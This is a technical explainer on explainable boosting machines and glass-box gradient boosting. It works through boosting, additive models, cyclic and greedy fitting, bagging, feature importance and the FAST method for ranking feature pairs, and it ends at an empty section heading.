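# Glass-box gradient boosting: boosted tree models whose feature contributions can be read separately

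## Gradient boosting, additive models and what it means to read a feature's contribution

Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that builds a predictor from many small decision trees. It works on tables of data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature of that case, such as age or income. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the finished model adds up the outputs of all the trees. The resulting boosted tree ensemble is often accurate but usually far too complex for a person to follow. Glass-box gradient boosting uses the same procedure but limits which features each tree may use. The sum then separates into one curve per feature, sometimes with a few heatmaps for chosen pairs of features, and anyone can check a prediction by adding up the values read from them.

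The idea joins two older ones from statistics: boosting, and the generalised additive model.

### Boosting small trees

A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a number. One split might separate patients over 65 from the rest, and a second might divide the over-65s by blood pressure. Each patient lands in one group, called a leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same output. In the simplest case, that output is the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf. A single small tree is easy to read but usually predicts poorly.

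Gradient boosting of such trees goes back to Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). The procedure starts from a constant prediction F₀, which for squared loss is the average outcome, and then repeats three steps:

1. For each training case, compute the pseudo-residual, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction. It gives the direction in which that case's prediction should move.
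2. Fit a small tree to the pseudo-residuals by least squares.
3. Add the tree to the model, scaled down by a learning rate ν between 0 and 1: Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·hₘ(x).

With squared loss, ½(y − F)², the pseudo-residual is y − F, the ordinary error. Suppose the outcome is 14 and the current prediction is 10, so the pseudo-residual is 4. If the next tree puts this case in a leaf with value 3, and ν is 0.1, the prediction moves to 10.3, and the tree after that is fitted to the remaining error of 3.7.

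Yes-or-no outcomes need a different loss, the negative log-likelihood. The model's running total F now stands for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. With y coded as 1 or 0, the pseudo-residual is y − p. If the model gave a 0.2 probability of death, the pseudo-residual is 0.8 for a patient who died and −0.2 for one who survived. (Friedman's own two-class formula looks different because it codes outcomes as ±1 and models half the log-odds, but it gives twice the same difference.) No closed formula gives the best leaf value under this loss, so Friedman takes a single Newton step, which in log-odds units is the sum of y − p over the leaf divided by the sum of p(1 − p).

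The learning rate is one reason these ensembles grow so large. In a simulation with 5,000 training cases, Friedman found that with full-sized steps the best model had 15 trees and an error 0.48 times that of the best constant prediction. At a learning rate of 0.06, the best model had 326 trees and the ratio was 0.32.

### Why the sum of trees resists reading

A tree might add 1 to the score when age is above 65 and blood pressure is below 100, and add nothing otherwise. Being over 65 then raises the score by 1 for a patient with a pressure of 90 but makes no difference for a patient with a pressure of 130, so the 1 can't be attributed to either feature alone. No pair of separate curves, f(age) + g(pressure), can reproduce this, because in any such sum a given change in age changes the score by the same amount at every pressure.

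A main effect is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone. An interaction is a part that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of main effects can reproduce. Friedman writes a general function of the features as a sum of both:

F(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The first sum holds the main effects, the second holds the interactions between pairs of features, and further sums cover triples and larger groups. A tree with J leaves can contain interactions among at most J − 1 features, and adding trees together does not raise this limit. Two-leaf trees therefore give only main effects. But Friedman's simulations mostly used 11 leaves on data with ten features, so a single tree could contain an interaction among all ten. Working models can be much larger. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*,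 timed their method on an ensemble of 1,000 trees over 100 features, where each tree was ten splits deep and could have up to 1,024 leaves.

The word "additive" causes some confusion because it has two senses, which Friedman separates. Every boosted ensemble is additive in the sense that it is a sum of trees. An ensemble can be read feature by feature only if it is also additive in a stricter sense, as a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature.

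### Generalised additive models

Models that are additive in this stricter sense are older than gradient boosting. In an ordinary linear model each feature contributes a coefficient times its value, so its effect is always a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight line with a smooth function whose form they left to the data. The resulting generalised additive model, or GAM, has the form

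g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The constant β₀ is the intercept. Each fⱼ is a shape function, the curve that gives feature j's contribution at each of its values. For example, the curve for age might be flat until 50 and then rise. The whole right-hand side is the score.

The link function g connects the score to the predicted quantity. For a numerical outcome such as a price, g can leave the score unchanged, and the sum of the contributions is then the prediction, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* points out. For probabilities, the usual link is the log-odds. A sum of curves can take any value, and converting it from log-odds to a probability guarantees a result between 0 and 1.

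Adding 5 to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the blood-pressure curve would shift both curves without changing any prediction, so a convention is needed to fix their heights. Hastie and Tibshirani require every function to average zero. Boosted versions do the same, and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), an engineering application, describes this centring. A contribution of zero therefore means that the contribution equals the feature's average contribution, not that the feature is irrelevant.

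The formula doesn't specify how to estimate the curves. Hastie and Tibshirani used scatterplot smoothers, such as a straight line fitted separately to the data near each point. *BAM* (2026) lists newer options, including Gaussian processes, boosted decision trees and a small neural network for each feature. The most widely used boosted version is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released in an open-source Python library (*InterpretML*, 2019).

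Researchers call such models glass-box models. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, take the term to mean that the predictive function is fully observable over the whole range of inputs. A reader who can see the whole function can still struggle to interpret it. *BAM* says that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own, so it restricts them to compact formulas. The number of curves also matters, since a reader has to interpret 100 of them in a model with 100 features.

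### One prediction worked by hand

Suppose a hospital model predicts the risk of death from age and blood pressure. The intercept is −2.0. At this patient's age the age curve stands at +0.6, and at her blood pressure the other curve stands at −0.1. The score is

−2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = −1.5

and undoing the log-odds gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 0.18. The software does nothing more complicated. As Nori and colleagues describe it, each function acts as a lookup table that returns one number, and the program adds the numbers and converts the total. It can also sort them to show which features mattered most for this patient.

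The +0.6 is exact. It is the number that went into the calculation, and any other patient of the same age gets the same +0.6 whatever their blood pressure. It also has a fixed meaning on the odds scale, where it multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, about 1.8. It has no fixed meaning as a change in probability, because that depends on where the rest of the score already stands:

| Score before adding age | Probability before | Probability after adding 0.6 | Rise |
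| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5.0 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| −2.1 (the patient above) | 10.9% | 18.2% | 7.3 points |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 14.6 points |

The curve for age shows how outcomes varied with age in the training data, given the other features in the model, and not the causal effect of age. If doctors immediately treat patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and the treatment works, the fitted curve may associate low pressure with low predicted risk. Someone could read that curve correctly and still wrongly conclude that low pressure protects patients. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, likewise distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works.

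The curve is also an estimate, and another sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different one. A linear model has standard formulas for that uncertainty. Estimating it for an explainable boosting machine usually means refitting the model on many resampled datasets, which takes a lot of computing (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*).

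### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

The alternative is to leave the ensemble unconstrained and apply a separate explanation method after training. Friedman included one such method, the partial dependence plot, in his 2001 paper and recommended it for any black-box model. To plot the dependence on age, the program sets age to 40 in every training case, averages the predictions, then repeats this for age 41 and so on.

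For the tree from earlier, if a fifth of the patients have a blood pressure below 100, the plot shows a step of 0.2 at age 65, even though each patient's score changes by either 1 or 0 at that age. According to Friedman, the plot describes a feature's effect completely only if that effect combines with the rest of the model purely by addition or purely by multiplication.

SHAP, probably the best-known of the later methods, explains one prediction at a time. It calculates how the expected output changes as the features are revealed one by one, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average output of 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP attributes 30 of the 60 points above the average to each symptom. When the researchers showed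 the same tree to 34 people recruited online, an equal split was also the most popular answer.

For the next patient, who has a fever and no cough, the output is 0, and the same formula gives fever +10 and cough −30. Both patients have a fever, but it contributes 30 points for the first and 10 for the second. Both sets of contributions add up correctly, but no single curve or table gives fever's contribution, because the method has to divide a joint effect between two features. An additive model has no joint effect to divide, so if its features are statistically independent, the SHAP values of its score are the values of the centred shape functions.

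Rudin argues more broadly that an explanation of a black box cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it would *be* the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the model can use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

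This argument works best against stand-in models of that sort. It is weaker against SHAP, whose values for a case add up exactly to the output they explain, so the 90% arithmetic does not apply. But SHAP loses the structure. "Fever 30, cough 30" does not show whether the two symptoms act separately or only together, which a doctor would often want to know.

### Where boosting and additive models meet

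Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, had already noticed that a very simple kind of boosting produces an additive model by itself. They looked at stumps, which are trees with a single split. A stump uses one feature, so its output depends on one feature. Suppose one stump adds 0.2 for everyone over 50 and another adds 0.3 for everyone over 65. Together they make a small staircase in age: 0 up to 50, then 0.2, then 0.5 from 65 onwards. Collect all the stumps that split on age, however many hundreds there are, and their sum is still a function of age alone. Doing the same for every feature gives

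F(x) = Σ gⱼ(xⱼ)

where gⱼ adds up all the stumps that use feature j. This is a GAM on the log-odds scale, with staircases in place of smooth curves.

The same paper gives an early measurement of how the restriction affects accuracy. In one simulation, the true boundary between two classes was additive in ten features. After 800 rounds, three of the four boosting variants misclassified 5.4% of cases with stumps and 7.2% with eight-leaf trees. In a second simulation, where six features interacted in pairs, the lowest error was 35% with stumps and 13.4% with four-leaf trees.

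Friedman and colleagues point out that trees larger than stumps also add up to one function per feature, provided that all the splits within each tree use the same feature. Ordinary boosting is unlikely to grow such trees, because it picks the best available split at each step and so tends to bring every important feature into every tree. The fitting procedure therefore has to impose this restriction, and explainable boosting machines do so by growing each tree on a single feature and cycling through the features.

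## Fitting one curve per feature

Cyclic boosting rotates through the features in this way, fitting one small tree at a time. It uses residuals, small trees and a learning rate as ordinary gradient boosting does, and differs only in how the program picks the feature for each tree.

### One round at a time

Before any boosting, the program sorts each feature's values into bins. A bin is a range of neighbouring values, such as ages 61 to 62, and the program usually chooses the ranges so that every bin holds about the same number of training cases. The purpose is speed. As Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, explain, the slowest part of growing a tree is the search for the best split, and with bins the program only has to try the boundaries between them. A categorical feature, such as country, gets one bin per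 category. The bins stay the same throughout training. The fitting then runs as follows:

1. Set every curve to zero in every bin. Start the prediction at the average outcome.
2. Take the first feature. For each training case, compute the residual left by all the curves together.
3. Fit a tree with a few leaves to these residuals, and let it split on this feature only. Each leaf covers a run of neighbouring bins, and its value is the average residual of the cases in those bins.
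4. Multiply the leaf values by the learning rate and add them to the feature's curve.
5. Go to the next feature, recompute the residuals and do the same. After the last feature, the round is over and the next one begins.
6. After each round, measure the error on validation data, which are cases that the fitting does not use. Stop when that error no longer improves.

A dataset with four rows is small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, each 0 or 1, and the targets are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the rows (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The learning rate is 0.1. The average target is 1.5, so the first residuals are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

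The tree for feature 1 puts the first two rows in one leaf, with an average residual of −1, and the last two in the other, with an average of +1. After shrinking, curve 1 is −0.1 for a value of 0 and +0.1 for a value of 1. The residuals are now −1.4, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.4. The tree for feature 2 groups the first row with the third, which average −0.5, and the second with the fourth, which average +0.5. Curve 2 therefore moves to −0.05 and +0.05, which completes the first round.

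Each later round removes a tenth of the remaining error. After t rounds, curve 1 has values of ±(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and curve 2 has half that, so they approach ±1 and ±0.5.

| Row | Target | Prediction after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1.35 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 1.65 | 2.48 | 2.99 |

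After ten rounds both curves have the right shape but only 65% of their final height. Stopping early therefore flattens the curves, but with real data this is usually worth it because later rounds increasingly fit noise.

For other kinds of outcome, the pseudo-residual replaces the plain residual, and the leaf values change to match. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, give the algorithm for a general loss. They use it with a logarithmic link, which makes contributions multiplicative. For example, a contribution of 0.2 multiplies the expected number of claims by e^0.2, or about 1.22. They also relate the procedure to cyclic coordinate descent, an older optimisation method that adjusts one variable at a time.

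### From thousands of trees to one table

A tree that splits on one feature adds one number to each of that feature's bins. Once the program has added those numbers to the feature's curve, it can discard the tree. With 20 features and 2,000 rounds, it grows 40,000 trees and ends up with 20 tables, one per feature, and an intercept. The tables hold the exact sum of the trees.

InterpretML prints the tables for a toy model with three training rows: Peru and 7, with an outcome of 450; Fiji and 8, with 550; and Peru and 9, with 350. The intercept is 450, and the two tables are:

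| Feature | Bin | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Fiji | +84.55 |
| Country | Peru | −42.28 |
| Number | below 7.5 | +42.28 |
| Number | 7.5 up to 8.5 | +15.45 |
| Number | 8.5 and above | −57.72 |

For Fiji and 8, the prediction is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. The program centres each curve by subtracting its average over the training data from every bin and adding the same amount to the intercept. The country contributions in the tables therefore average zero over the three training rows, two for Peru and one for Fiji, and so do the contributions for the number.

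The outermost bins have no outer edge, so the curve is always flat beyond the data, whatever its trend up to that point. A number of 500 gets −57.72, the same as a 9. If a model's oldest training patients were about 95, it gives a patient of 105 the contribution of its oldest bin.

In this small model, Fiji and the number 8 occur only together, so moving 10 points from Fiji's contribution to the middle bin of the other table wouldn't change any prediction for the three training rows. The data don't determine how much of the high outcome comes from the country and how much from the number, so the division depends on the fitting procedure. This matters in larger models too.

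### Why the learning rate is low

The clearest case is a dataset in which two columns are exact copies. Suppose together they should contribute an effect of size 1, and the learning rate is r. The first feature takes r, which leaves 1 − r. The second takes a fraction r of what is left, or r(1 − r), which leaves (1 − r)². The next round repeats this on the smaller remainder. Over all rounds the first feature receives

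r + r(1 − r)² + r(1 − r)⁴ + … = r / (1 − (1 − r)²) = 1/(2 − r)

The second feature always receives 1 − r times as much as the first, so its total is (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| Learning rate | First feature's share | Second feature's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.04 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

All five models make the same predictions, but a reader would interpret them very differently. With full steps, whichever column comes first in the file looks decisive and its twin looks useless. With small steps the order hardly matters, which is the reason Nori and colleagues gave in 2019 for the EBM's very low learning rate.

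The even split is still only a convention. If the outcome depends on one column and the other is a copy, each curve shows only half of the true effect. Deleting either column and refitting would double the height of the other curve. A low learning rate makes the split stable and even, but it can't identify which feature the outcome depends on.

### How trees replaced splines

The established method for fitting a generalised additive model used splines, smooth curves made from polynomial pieces, and penalised bending. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) tested whether trees could do better, in what was then the largest experimental comparison of its kind. The EBM developed from this work.

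They built the curves from splines, single trees, bagged trees, boosted trees, or boosted bagged trees. Bagging means training many trees of the same kind, each on a random sample of the data, and averaging their predictions. They used 100 trees each time. In the boosted bagged version, each boosting step adds the average of 100 small trees instead of one tree.

They also compared three ways of fitting the curves together. Penalised least squares finds all the spline coefficients at once, and works only for splines. Gradient boosting cycles through the features, adding to each one's curve in turn. Backfitting also cycles through them, but at each visit it replaces the feature's curve with a new one fitted to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. The pseudocode for the two differs by a single line. On the twin-column example, backfitting behaves like boosting with a learning rate of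 1 and assigns the whole effect to the first column.

The 12 datasets had between 1,030 and 50,000 rows and at most 90 columns. Six had numerical outcomes, such as the strength of concrete, and six had two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The researchers divided each method's error by the error of penalised splines on the same dataset, so a ratio below 1.00 is better than splines. They then averaged the ratios, leaving out one synthetic dataset.

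| Model | Numerical outcomes | Two classes | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Splines, penalised least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted bagged trees, best size per dataset | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A random forest averages many large trees with no limit on which features they combine, so the last row indicates what is possible without the additive restriction. The researchers tried many versions of the tree-based method but only a few spline methods, which could have given the tree-based method an unfair advantage. To avoid this, they chose the number of leaves for each dataset using validation data, not test results. They usually chose two, three or four.

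The results for individual datasets vary a lot around these averages. The best tree-based method had 26% lower error than splines on spam and 14% lower on concrete, but almost the same error on an aircraft-control dataset. Splines were slightly better on a music dataset.

The gap to the random forest varies even more across datasets. Much of it comes from one task, deciding whether a printed letter belongs to the first or second half of the alphabet. The random forest got 6.2% of these wrong and the best additive model 17.2%. Without that dataset, the two-class averages would be 0.89 for the random forest and 0.93 for the additive model, instead of 0.80 and 0.94. On four of the 11 real datasets, the additive model was at least as accurate as the forest, though by small margins. On the synthetic data, where the truth was a sum of six curves, the forest's error was 0.55 and the additive model's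 was 0.03. As in the simulations by Friedman and colleagues, restricting a model to one curve per feature greatly reduces accuracy when features work in combination, and can improve it when they don't. A later section covers newer benchmarks, which compare additive models with stronger models.

Lou and colleagues split the error on the numerical datasets into bias and variance to find out why small trees beat splines. They drew ten training samples from each dataset, fitted every method to each sample, and compared the predictions for the same test cases. Variance is how much the prediction for a case changes from sample to sample, and bias is how far the average of the ten predictions lies from the outcome. Splines had very low variance but sometimes high bias, because the penalty on bending smoothed away real structure. Small trees had less bias and only a little more variance.

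Larger trees lost that advantage quickly. On a dataset about the activity of shared computers, boosted trees had an error of 2.68 with two leaves and 7.07 with 16, while splines had an error of 2.81. Bagging reduced the 16-leaf error to 4.16, still far worse than the splines. So the trees have to be small even when each uses only one feature.

Backfitting did about as well as boosting on numerical outcomes, but on the two-class datasets some runs diverged or never finished. It was also the slowest method, since it refits a feature's curve from scratch each time it returns to that feature.

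The tree-based curves were more jagged than the splines. Lou and colleagues defended the jaggedness by arguing that many real relationships have sudden jumps, for example where a lender or a hospital applies a fixed cut-off. They inferred from the lower error that the trees had captured real structure. That inference is reasonable for a curve as a whole, but a lower total error does not show that any particular jump is real.

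### The explainable boosting machine today

The EBM has changed a good deal since its first release in 2019. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists the current default settings, which aim for a balance between accuracy and computing time:

| Setting | Two classes | Numerical outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum bins per feature | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Leaves per tree | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 |
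| Smoothing rounds | 75 | 500 |
| Greedy steps per cyclic step | 10 | 10 |
| Outer bags | 14 | 14 |
| Inner bags | 0 | 0 |
| Share of rows kept for validation | 15% | 15% |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum rounds | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The defaults also add terms for pairs of features, which the next section explains. The March 2026 release notes, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), list no change to the boosting settings.

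The greedy steps are the largest departure from the 2012 algorithm. Strict rotation gives every feature the same number of updates, whether its curve is simple or complicated. According to the developer in the GitHub thread *Some hyperparameter questions*, this tended to overfit some features and underfit others, and some of the jaggedness in EBM graphs seemed to come from features updated too many times.

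The remedy is to choose features greedily, boosting the one whose latest tree had the largest gain, which is roughly how much the tree reduced the loss. The program already computes this gain when it fits a tree, so it keeps the latest value for every feature in a queue. The gains go out of date as the other curves change, but slowly, because the learning rate is low, and the program occasionally sweeps through all the features to refresh them. With 100 features and the default ratio of 10, there are 1,000 greedy steps for every sweep of 100 steps.

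A separate setting controls whether the sweeps change the curves. It now defaults to zero, so in the main phase of fitting the sweeps only refresh the gains, and the greedy steps do the boosting. "Cyclic boosting" therefore describes the original EBM better than the current default. Each tree still uses only one feature, so the model remains additive.

Greedy steps became the default in version 0.5.1, in February 2024. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, they can change the curves as well as the accuracy, so studies that used earlier versions with default settings tested a somewhat different algorithm. Setting the greedy ratio to zero produces models similar to the old ones.

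With the queue, two identical features still share their effect about evenly, because boosting one lowers its gain and the other comes next. If two features are only similar, the one with the slightly larger gain will tend to get more of the updates, and so more of the shared effect than it would under strict rotation.

Training starts with smoothing rounds, which are heavily regularized and set the basic shape of each curve before the normal rounds fill in the detail. Using more of them suits smooth relationships, and InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* raises the number to 5,000 for an example with synthetic data.

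Advice on the number of leaves has changed. In the GitHub discussion, which followed version 0.6.0 in 2024, the developer recommended three leaves for most datasets and called two "pretty bad". But the default for classification changed to two in March 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. Current guidance is that two leaves work better for smooth features, and three for categories and sharp jumps. Both numbers are within the range that Lou and colleagues found best.

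### Averaging over bags

The winning method of 2012 bagged inside every boosting step. In the current EBM this is called inner bagging, and it is off by default because 20 inner bags typically make training 20 times slower. According to InterpretML, inner bags can improve accuracy, but a small number usually makes the model worse, so the suggested settings to try are none or 20.

Outer bagging runs the entire fitting procedure 14 times. Each time, the program sets aside a different random 15% of the rows for validation and fits a complete set of curves to the rest. It then averages the 14 contributions in every bin. The result is still one table per feature, so bagging makes the model no harder to read, whereas a reader would have to examine all 14 trees to understand an average of large trees.

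The averaging smooths the curves, because a jump that depends on a few unusual cases will differ between bags. It also affects when to stop training. According to InterpretML, a little overfitting within each bag can improve the final model because it reduces bias, and the averaging then removes much of the extra variance. Each bag also starts with its features in a different random order, according to ecosyste.ms, so any small advantage from coming first largely averages out.

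The error bars come from the spread between the 14 bagged models. If the models give similar contributions for age 70, the grey band around the curve is narrow there. The band widens where their contributions differ, typically where there are few cases. The same calculation can give an uncertainty for a whole prediction.

These bands are not confidence intervals. Any two bags share most of their rows, so they differ less than two independent samples would. For a simple average, the spread between random 85% samples of the same data is about 0.42 times the true standard error (the square root of 0.15/0.85). If EBM curves behave similarly, their bands are much too narrow to be read as standard errors. Formal intervals need a different construction, described later with the other mathematical results.

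### Ranking the features

Importance scores help readers choose which of a model's many curves to look at first. By default, the EBM scores a feature by averaging the absolute value of its contribution over all training cases. In the four-row example, curve 1 ends at ±1 and curve 2 at ±0.5, so their importances are 1 and 0.5. The main alternative is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

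The two measures can rank features differently. InterpretML's *Group Importances* computes both for a model of diabetes progression. Sex has the fourth-highest average contribution, at 10.4, but the seventh-highest range, at 20.8. One blood measurement has a smaller average, 7.3, but a much larger range, 53.1. Sex moves every patient's prediction by a moderate amount, while the blood measurement changes it a lot for a few patients and little for most. The range is therefore more useful for checking a model for rare but dangerous behaviour.

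The problem of the twin columns also affects importance scores. The same page fits an EBM to census data to predict who has a high income. Education appears twice in the data, as a named level and as a number for that level. The named version has an importance of 0.11 and the numbered version 0.43. A reader who saw only the first would conclude that education hardly matters. The library can also score the two as a group by adding their contributions for each person before taking the absolute value, which gives 0.51.

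Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that an EBM gives every feature a curve, so even a feature of low importance stays in the model. An ordinary boosted ensemble can leave out an irrelevant feature, because no tree has to split on it. Greenwell's model of who buys caravan insurance has 85 features and therefore 85 curves, plus 77 terms for pairs of features. The library lets users delete terms after fitting, but they have to choose which ones.

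### Missing values, categories and monotone curves

Missing values get their own bin in every table. By default, the program puts this bin in a separate leaf at each boosting step, so the missing cases get their own contribution and do not affect the rest of the curve. This can overfit when only a few values are missing. Users can instead place the missing bin at the low or high end of the curve, or let the program choose the best leaf for it at each step.

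The contribution for missing values can be informative. In a hospital, a missing blood test may mean that the doctor saw no need for one, and the model can learn to predict a lower risk from that. But the standard graphs leave this contribution out, and InterpretML gives a warning about it. To see it, the user has to look up the number in the table, or recode missing values as an extreme value, such as −1000, that will appear on the graph.

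Categories have no natural order, so a tree can't cut them into low and high. Since January 2025 the library has used a method that the statistician Fisher published in 1958 and that LightGBM, a popular boosting library, also uses. At each step it sorts the categories by their average residual and looks for the best cut in that order. A country with only three cases can have an extreme average by chance, so the default settings pool categories with fewer than ten cases. A category that never occurred in training goes to a special bin, which contributes zero in InterpretML's examples.

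Sometimes the user knows which way a curve should go. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. InterpretML can enforce such a monotone constraint during training, but recommends applying it afterwards. If the income curve is not allowed to fall during training, boosting can reproduce the fall through another feature correlated with income. The income curve then looks right, but the model still contains the behaviour the lender wanted to prevent.

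The later correction uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. For contributions of 1, 3 and 2 in three equally full bins, it keeps the 1 and replaces the other two with their average, giving 1, 2.5 and 2.5. This changes only the one curve, so if the model also has a term for income together with age, that term can still lower the score as income rises. A lender who must guarantee that this never happens has to leave such pairs out.

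## Adding pairs of features and separating their effects

With one curve per feature, every patient of the same age gets the same contribution for age. That is a mistake whenever the effect of age depends on something else, and more trees or more data won't correct it. Suppose an outcome is 4 when two yes-or-no features, A and B, are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and that the four combinations are equally common. The best additive model has an intercept of 1, and each feature adds 1 when its value is 1 and subtracts 1 when its value is 0:

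| A | B | Outcome | Additive prediction | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The model is off by 1 in every row. The residuals average zero at each value of A and at each value of B, so no change to either curve can reduce the overall error.

In 2013 the group that had compared trees with splines proposed a remedy. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms that depend on two features at once:

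g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

They called the result GA2M, for generalised additive model plus interactions. The second sum covers only a limited number of chosen pairs. Each pair term is a grid with one number for every combination of bins, and a heatmap can display it. In the example, a grid holding the four residuals makes the model exact. A prediction is still a sum of table entries, but some tables now have two dimensions. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes the EBM as a fast implementation of GA2M.

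### What counts as an interaction

Two features can appear together in a formula without interacting. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so doubling x₁ adds about 1.39 whatever the value of x₃, and one curve for each feature is enough to show this term. In the product x₂x₃, the effect of x₂ depends on x₃. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 when x₃ is 1 and 5 when x₃ is 5, so (x₂, x₃) is the only pair that needs a heatmap.

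Two features of any smooth function interact if differentiating it with respect to one and then the other gives a result that is not zero everywhere. *SAILS* (2026) states this test formally. The derivative of log(x₁²x₃) with respect to x₁ is 2/x₁, which doesn't contain x₃, so differentiating again with respect to x₃ gives zero and the two features don't interact. For x₂x₃, differentiating with respect to x₂ and then x₃ gives 1, so those features do interact.

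Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the score. The product x₁x₂ is an interaction, yet its logarithm is a sum of two curves, one for each feature. An insurance model with a logarithmic link can therefore omit a heatmap that a model of the same claims would need without the link. Similarly, features whose contributions simply add up in log-odds can still interact in probability. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses the puzzle of the product and its logarithm at some length.

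### How FAST ranks the pairs

There are 190 possible pairs among 20 features and 4,950 among 100. Fitting a proper heatmap to each one would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a method called FAST, which scores every pair with a very crude model:

1. Fit the one-feature curves and compute the residual of each training case.
2. Sort each feature into bins. For one pair of features, go through the cases once and record the sum of the residuals and the number of cases in every combination of bins.
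3. Place one cut on each feature. This divides the grid into four quadrants, and the crude model predicts the mean residual in each.
4. Calculate how much these four predictions reduce the squared error.
5. Try every combination of cuts, and keep the largest reduction as the pair's score.
6. Do this for all pairs and rank them.

If a quadrant has n cases whose residuals sum to S, its prediction is S/n, and the reduction in total squared error in step 4 is S²/n. The program therefore needs only n and S for each quadrant and doesn't have to revisit the individual cases.

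Take a grid with three bins per feature and ten cases in each cell. The entries are sums of residuals:

| | Feature 2 low | Feature 2 middle | Feature 2 high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 low | 6 | 2 | −8 |
| Feature 1 middle | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Feature 1 high | −8 | −2 | 10 |

Every row and column adds up to zero because the curves have already removed whatever a single feature can explain. Cutting both features between middle and high gives a top-left quadrant with a sum of 10 over 40 cases. Subtracting from the row and column totals gives −10 over 20 cases in both the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, and 10 over 10 cases in the bottom-right. The reduction is 100/40 + 100/20 + 100/20 + 100/10 = 22.5. The other three combinations of cuts give 14.4, 14.4 and 8.1, so this pair's score is 22.5.

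Cumulative histograms, which are tables of running totals, give the top-left sum for every combination of cuts. Each sum is the running total along the current row plus the top-left sum from the row above. In the example, adding 2 + 0 from the middle row to 8 from the row above gives the 10.

With 32 bins per feature, a pair of features has 961 combinations of cuts. Scanning 10,000 cases for each combination would take about 9.6 million steps per pair, whereas FAST scans the cases once and then works on 1,024 cells. Its running time per pair grows with N + b², where N is the number of cases and b the number of bins. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of features, so 5,000 features give about 12.5 million pairs.

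EBMs still use FAST to choose pairs, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes. InterpretML also offers FAST as a separate function, *measure_interactions*, which uses 32 bins by default and returns the pairs with their strengths, so a user can see where the strengths tail off. According to ecosyste.ms, the scoring has also used the second derivatives of the loss since February 2024. For yes-or-no outcomes, these are the p(1 − p) terms in Friedman's Newton step.

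### Curves first, pairs on the residuals

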